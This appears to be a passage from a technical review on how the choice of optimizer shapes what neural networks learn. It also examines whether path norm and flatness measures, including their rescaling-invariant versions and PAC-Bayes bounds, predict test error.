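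In the paired runs, forecasts from two optimizers differed by 5.0% to 16.7% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. There is no contradiction here. If two models have the same root mean square error σ and their errors have correlation ρ, their forecasts differ by

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

A difference of 16.7% requires a correlation of about 0.986. Most of each model's error comes from movements that neither can predict, and this shared error hides the disagreement between them.

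The disagreement can matter when someone acts on the forecasts. Cortesi and colleagues sorted stocks into portfolios by predicted volatility. Two fully connected networks gave portfolios with nearly the same risk-adjusted return before costs (0.420 and 0.411), but one required about 55% more trading. Part of the period behind these figures overlapped with the training data, so they illustrate a difference in behaviour rather than what a trader would have earned.

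The twelve combinations also differ in their tuned step sizes and weight decay, so the results compare whole training recipes rather than update rules alone. Some runs had not reached a minimum. When the researchers continued training the fully connected SGD network with a step size ten times smaller, the loss kept falling and the steepest curvature rose from about 29 to 85, so a different schedule might have changed the function that SGD produced. Even so, the paired runs are among the clearest evidence that different optimizers can produce networks with almost equal accuracy but different predictions.

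### New inputs, rare classes and further training

Test error is an average over one set of examples, so it cannot reveal differences between networks that appear only on other inputs. For example, when the earlier ReLU unit with two inputs was trained on the input (1, 1) with target 2, gradient descent reached the path values (1.50, 0.50) from one start and (2.00, 0.00) from a rescaled version of it. Both networks fit the training example, and if the two inputs are equal in every test example, they also agree on the whole test set. If the second input later breaks and reads zero, the first network's output drops by a quarter and the second network's output does not change.

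An average can also hide errors on a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of the test set, a classifier that gets 5% of every class wrong has the same overall error as one that gets half of the rare class and about 4.5% of everything else wrong. Zhang and colleagues found a related trade-off when they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. Moving the update from SGD with momentum towards Adam lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, and it changed which images were hardest. CIFAR-100 has equally common classes, so this is only indirect evidence about rare classes.

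Two networks can also behave differently once training resumes. Weight rescaling is the extreme case because it leaves the function unchanged. Kim's rescaled language model matched the original at the restart and then fell behind it, so no test of the function at the restart could have predicted the difference.

To study further training on new tasks, Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from the same weights in each of ten trials, and stopped training on each version when test error was lowest. At the end, networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across the three versions, which means they had forgotten less. The outputs of their hidden units also varied in fewer independent directions.

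In another experiment, a network was trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it also kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's step size did not remove the difference, so larger steps are not the whole explanation. But these are small networks on a simple dataset, and the experiments do not show that the more compact representation caused the network to forget less. A network that changes less on a new task will usually forget less of the old one, so it would help to compare the optimizers after equal changes to the network's outputs.

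Language-model pretraining usually shows each passage only once or a few times, so the generalisation gap between training loss and loss on new text is small for any optimizer. A lower loss after a fixed number of steps therefore mostly reflects faster training. Testing whether optimizers produce different kinds of language model would require matching the models on loss and then comparing them on particular tasks, on unfamiliar text or after fine-tuning.

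### Choosing an optimizer for the solutions it finds

Pascanu and colleagues defend a position that goes beyond their experiments, which they describe as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They argue that the architecture limits which functions a network can represent, and that the optimizer helps to determine which of those functions training finds. They want researchers to design optimizers for properties such as sparsity or resistance to forgetting, even if this makes the optimizers somewhat slower.

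Their example for sparsity is Powerpropagation, an existing method that replaces each weight θ with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α > 1, and trains φ instead. Small weights then move slowly, so many stay near zero, and deleting them does little harm. Pascanu and colleagues point out that keeping θ and multiplying its gradient by |θ|^β could have the same effect. By the chain rule, the two methods agree for very small steps when β = 2 − 2/α, apart from a constant in the step size.

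This family of updates comes close to rescaling invariance. When rescaling multiplies a weight by s, the step becomes s^(β−1) times as large. Invariance requires the step to scale by s too, so β must equal 2. In Powerpropagation, β approaches 2 as α grows but never reaches it. With α = 2, β is 1 and the step does not change with s, as in Adam. An optimizer can favour sparse solutions without being rescaling-invariant, so the two properties need separate tests.

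Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that such preferences can often be put into the architecture instead, as Powerpropagation does, but argue that some are easier to express through the optimizer. Someone fine-tuning a large trained model usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose how to train it. The experiments on MNIST and stock prices support the premise that different optimizers can lead to different functions or representations. They do not test whether anyone can reliably design an optimizer to produce a chosen property in a large model.

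## Whether path norm and flatness predict test error

Different optimizers can produce different functions, as the stock-price forecasts showed, but that does not explain why one function predicts new data better than another. A common explanation is that the better optimizer finds a "simpler" solution. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity that can be computed without the test set, and networks with lower test error should tend to score as simpler. Researchers have mostly tried the path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path from input to output, and flatness, which is how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly.

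A useful measure must also give rescaling-equivalent weights the same value, because they compute the same function and so have the same test error. The path norm does this, but the usual definitions of flatness do not.

### How rescaling changes flatness

Suppose the network u · ReLU(vx) has to output 1 for the input 1, so its loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every positive pair with uv = 1 is a minimum. The second derivative there is u² with respect to v and v² with respect to u, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and u² + v². The curvature is zero in the direction that rescaling moves the weights. The largest curvature, u² + v², is 2 at (u, v) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both pairs give the same output for every input.

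Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) prove in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a ReLU network can be rescaled, without changing the network's function, so that its largest curvature exceeds any chosen number. Rescaling can also sharpen many directions at once. If the Hessian has r positive eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, some rescaling makes at least r − n of those eigenvalues exceed any chosen number.

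They also examined two definitions of flatness that do not use the Hessian. The table applies all three to the two-weight example.

| Definition | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest curvature | 2 | 100.01 |
| Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Area of the connected region with loss below 0.005 | Infinite | Infinite |

The highest nearby loss rises because the outgoing weight at (10, 0.1) is so small that a change of 0.1 can remove or double it. In a larger network, one can shrink a layer's incoming weights until setting them all to zero counts as a small change, which makes the network give the same output for every input. The low-loss region follows the curve uv = 1 and narrows so slowly as v grows that its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with nonzero layers has infinite volume by this definition, so volume cannot distinguish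 between good and bad minima.

These results show which weights can exist, but not which ones ordinary training finds. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard methods, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends flatness by calling the counterexamples pathological and citing a strong correlation between sharpness and test error in practice.

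That defence is weaker when the networks come from different optimizers, which can reach the same function with weights at different scales. From (10, 0.1), with target 2, gradient descent, sign descent and Path-SGD all reached uv = 2, so they learned the same function with different weights. The largest curvature is about 100 for gradient descent's solution, 102 for sign descent's and 200 for Path-SGD's, which makes Path-SGD's solution look twice as sharp as gradient descent's.

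### Flatness measures that survive rescaling

One response to the problem is to measure each change relative to the size of the weight. A 10% increase in both weights has the same effect on the output at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1). Relative curvature is calculated by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the two weights it refers to. Rescaling multiplies those weights by some factors and divides the entry by the same factors, so the product stays the same. In the example, the largest relative curvature is 2 at every minimum.

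Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) used a measure of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They looked for the largest perturbation, in proportion to the weights, that kept training error at or below 10%. They made perturbations proportional to avoid flipping the signs of small weights, but this also removes most of the dependence on scale. A later version adds a small constant to the size of the perturbation, so it is only approximately invariant. With relative perturbations of 10%, the constant of 0.001 is larger than the proportional part for any weight smaller than 0.01.

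Another approach is to rescale the network's weights to a standard form, without changing the function it computes, before measuring anything. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) does this for the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature around the trained weights to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. The method also estimates the marginal likelihood, a score for how well a model explains its training data, and uses it to choose how strongly to pull the weights towards zero.

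Pal and Rai made 20 rescaled copies of one network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The copies gave the same class scores, but the standard method gave strengths that differed by a factor of up to 4.14, and the resulting class probabilities differed by up to 0.26. Standardising the weights first removed these differences. In another test, the standardised score ranked a network with 64 units per layer above one with 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the standard score ranked the wider network higher in all 400 comparisons. A measure that depends on scale can therefore reverse a ranking even though neither network's predictions have changed.

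The correction improved uncertainty estimates but not accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.248 to 0.130, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. For residual networks with batch normalisation, the trained weights were already close to the standard ones, and the correction barely changed the predictions.

Requiring invariance to weight rescaling also leaves several possible measures. One can set each unit's incoming norm to 1, set its outgoing norm to 1, or make the two norms equal, and the resulting scores differ. On Fashion-MNIST, the marginal likelihood favoured a point between incoming norms of 1 and equal norms.

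A measure that is invariant to rescaling can still be affected by other changes of variable. Suppose one trains the cube root of a weight θ instead of θ itself. The curvature at a minimum becomes 9 times larger if θ = 1 and 144 times larger if θ = 8, so the flatter of two minima can become the sharper one. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness means little until one specifies and justifies the choice of parameters.

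### How tight the bounds are

The path norm has a theoretical link to test error. The version with p = 1 adds up the absolute path values and limits how much the outputs can change. If each input changes by at most some amount, each output changes by at most that amount times the path norm. A network with a small path norm therefore cannot fit rapidly varying labels. This idea has been used to prove a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the gap between test and training loss that holds with high probability.

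Earlier path-norm bounds did not cover networks that combine biases, skip connections, pooling and several outputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the path norm to such networks and proved a bound that is, up to a constant,

(LB/√n) · r · √(D ln(PK) + ln(d_in · d_out)).

Here r is the path norm, n is the number of training examples, and B is a limit on the size of the inputs. L is a limit on how fast the loss can change with the outputs, D is the depth, and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. P and K describe the pooling layers. The last factor grows slowly, so r and n matter most.

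Many other bounds multiply the norms of the layers. The path norm is never larger than the corresponding product, and it can be far smaller. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weight 100 and outgoing weight 0, and another has incoming weight 0 and outgoing weight 100. The network always outputs zero and its path norm is zero, but the product of the layers' norms is 10,000.

Even so, the bound is useless as a guarantee on a realistic network. For an 18-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, Gonon and colleagues found that the bound would have to shrink by about 30 orders of magnitude to match the observed error. Because it falls in proportion to 1/√n, doing this with data alone would take about 10⁶⁰ times as many images. Removing many of the network's weights lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude, which still leaves a gap of about 17.

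One reason for such large values is that the path norm ignores cancellation. If two identical hidden units have incoming weight 1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, their contributions cancel for every input, but they add 2 to the path norm. A deep network has a very large number of paths, so the sum of their absolute values can be huge while the outputs stay moderate.

#### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to networks with weights drawn at random from a distribution Q, usually centred on the trained weights. The bound guarantees that, with high probability, the average test error of these networks is at most their average training error plus a penalty that grows with the distance between Q and a distribution P chosen before seeing the data.

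Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, start from a version whose penalty is

t/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / t.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and t is a positive number fixed in advance. (The paper prints t² in the first term, but the usual proof gives t.)

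Rescaling the weights can change the divergence. In the two-weight network, let P be a standard normal distribution and let Q give each weight a standard deviation equal to its size. The divergence is then 1 at (1, 1) and about 99 at (10, 0.1). Rouchouse and colleagues prove that the smallest divergence over all rescalings can be used instead, because rescaling does not change which functions the random networks compute. They also give an algorithm that finds this minimum when P is a normal distribution centred on zero.

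They tested it on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with about 5.2 million. The divergence typically shrank about fourfold and the bound about twofold. This matches the formula. With the best t and a negligible ln(1/δ), the penalty is √(KL/2n), so dividing the divergence by four halves the penalty. Some bounds fell below 1 and so became non-vacuous, meaning they rule out some error rates.

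Much of the gain can come from unequal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights rather than from badly scaled training. In the MNIST experiments, P had a standard deviation of 1 and Q one of 0.03, so even a weight centred on zero added about 3 to the divergence. A unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, all centred on zero, therefore adds about 2,390. Rescaling P to match Q on the incoming weights removes their contribution and increases that of the outgoing weights, leaving a total of about 65. Trained weights are not zero, so the actual reduction is smaller.

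These bounds are still far above the actual test errors. The MNIST networks had an average test error of 2.5%, whereas even a bound just below 100% would count as non-vacuous. All the networks were trained with SGD, so the experiments do not test whether the bound is lower for optimizers that generalise better.

### Correlations across thousands of networks

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly, so Jiang and colleagues tested how well different measures rank them. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, step size, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. Each run stopped when the training cross-entropy reached about 0.01. Repeated runs and a set of SVHN networks brought the total to more than 10,000. All the networks used batch normalisation, which the researchers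 merged into the neighbouring weights before computing more than 40 measures.

Their main statistic was Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks in the correct order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A τ of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings.

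| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over the seven settings | τ when only the optimizer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.153 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.297 |
| Sharpness bound, without relative perturbations | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.297 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.187 |
| Bound based on the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.131 |
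| Training cross-entropy | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.149 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.374 |

A τ of 0.373 means that the path norm ranked about 69% of all pairs correctly. Depth may account for most of this success. When only depth varied, the path norm scored 0.934, but its average over the other six settings was 0.21. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on a network's depth would score 0.362 over all pairs, almost as much as the path norm.

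When only the optimizer differed, the path norm predicted test error correctly about 58% of the time, and the training loss did equally well. Every run was meant to stop at the same training loss, which would have made the loss useless as a predictor, but the researchers estimated it from a sample of batches and the final values varied somewhat. Those differences might explain the path norm's small success. Relative sharpness did better, at about 65%.

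The study also compares optimizers directly at nearly equal training loss. Jiang and colleagues expected momentum SGD to have the smallest generalisation gap, followed by Adam and then RMSprop. This ranking scored −0.055, no better than chance, which is evidence against a general advantage for SGD. However, Adam's ε was 0.001, which is 100,000 times the default and makes Adam less adaptive. The score also covers all three step sizes for each optimizer rather than only the best one.

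#### A worst-case test

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*) looked for cases where a measure fails completely, which an average can hide. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ten for each of 1,000 combinations of step size, depth, width, dataset and training-set size. For each pair of combinations that differed in one setting, they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. They ignored changes too small to distinguish from sampling error.

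Each of the 24 measures, including the path norm, was wrong every time for at least one such pair of combinations. The path norm did well on average, and on SVHN alone it was reliable in most comparisons. Norm-based measures also predicted the effect of the step size better than the others did.

Dziugaite and colleagues did not reproduce the path norm's best result from the earlier study. When they varied depth on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average. They note that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, so the relation between path norm and depth may hold only for certain training setups. *Position* (2025), which scores such measures on three convolutional architectures, also argues that many are fragile.

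All 10,000 runs used SGD with momentum, so the study provides considerable evidence about how reliable the path norm is in general, but none about whether it explains differences between optimizers.

### From correlation to intervention

A measure can predict test error without affecting it. For example, a larger step size might lower sharpness and test error independently, in which case reducing sharpness some other way would not lower test error. Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by holding up to two settings fixed and measuring how much information a measure still gave about which of two networks had the larger generalisation gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the path norm scored 0.024 and relative sharpness 0.054 in the least favourable case. This method does not rule out a common cause among the settings that still varied.

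Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates the training data with the widest possible margin. Its test error has an upper bound proportional to the norm of its weights. But multiplying all the weights by ten makes the bound ten times larger without changing any prediction. Among classifiers trained this way, a small norm is correlated with low error because data with a wide margin produce both.

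The path norm can also change without changing the predicted classes. For example, multiplying a network's last layer by ten multiplies the path norm and every class score by ten. The path norm is invariant to rescaling hidden units, but that does not help here because this change affects only one layer. Dividing the path norm by the margin removes the problem, and Dziugaite and colleagues included that version among their measures. Stopping every run at the same cross-entropy also helps because it keeps the scores on roughly similar scales.

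Sharpness-aware training comes closer to a real intervention, because it changes the function the network learns. It steers the weights away from places where a small change would raise the loss. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* cites its success on many tasks as evidence that flatness matters. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows why this does not follow. In some two-layer ReLU networks, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In still other cases, the algorithms find solutions that generalise well even though some of the flattest ones do not, so something other than low sharpness must be responsible for their success.

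The relation between flatness and test error can reverse when the amount of data changes. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, weights learned from a large dataset looked sharp when the loss was measured on a small part of it, but they generalised better than the flat minima found by training on that part alone. The flat minima all performed worse than the best sharp ones and better than the worst.

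To test whether an optimizer generalises better because it lowers some measure, an experimenter could start with two optimizers that reach the same training loss but different test errors. If the better one also has the lower value of the measure, the experimenter could add a penalty to the other optimizer's objective until the two values match, while keeping the training losses equal. If the measure is the cause, the difference in test error should then shrink or disappear, and raising the measure under the better optimizer should increase its test error. The penalty has to change the function the network computes, since lowering curvature by rescaling the finished network cannot affect its test error.

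Lowering test error with one penalty would not be enough to show that the measure itself matters, because the penalty may also change other properties of the network. If the measure does matter, different ways of reaching the same value should give similar test errors, and a penalty that leaves the measure unchanged should not work equally well. A failed penalty is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can make training harder, and that the optimizer may already keep the measure low without one. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest intervening on the weights during SGD training, which might help isolate the effect of the optimizer's implicit regularisation.

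On CIFAR-10, Meng and colleagues' penalty on basis paths helped G-SGD about as much as ordinary weight decay helped SGD. The improvement could therefore be a general benefit of regularisation, and we cannot tell from the test errors alone whether smaller path values caused it.
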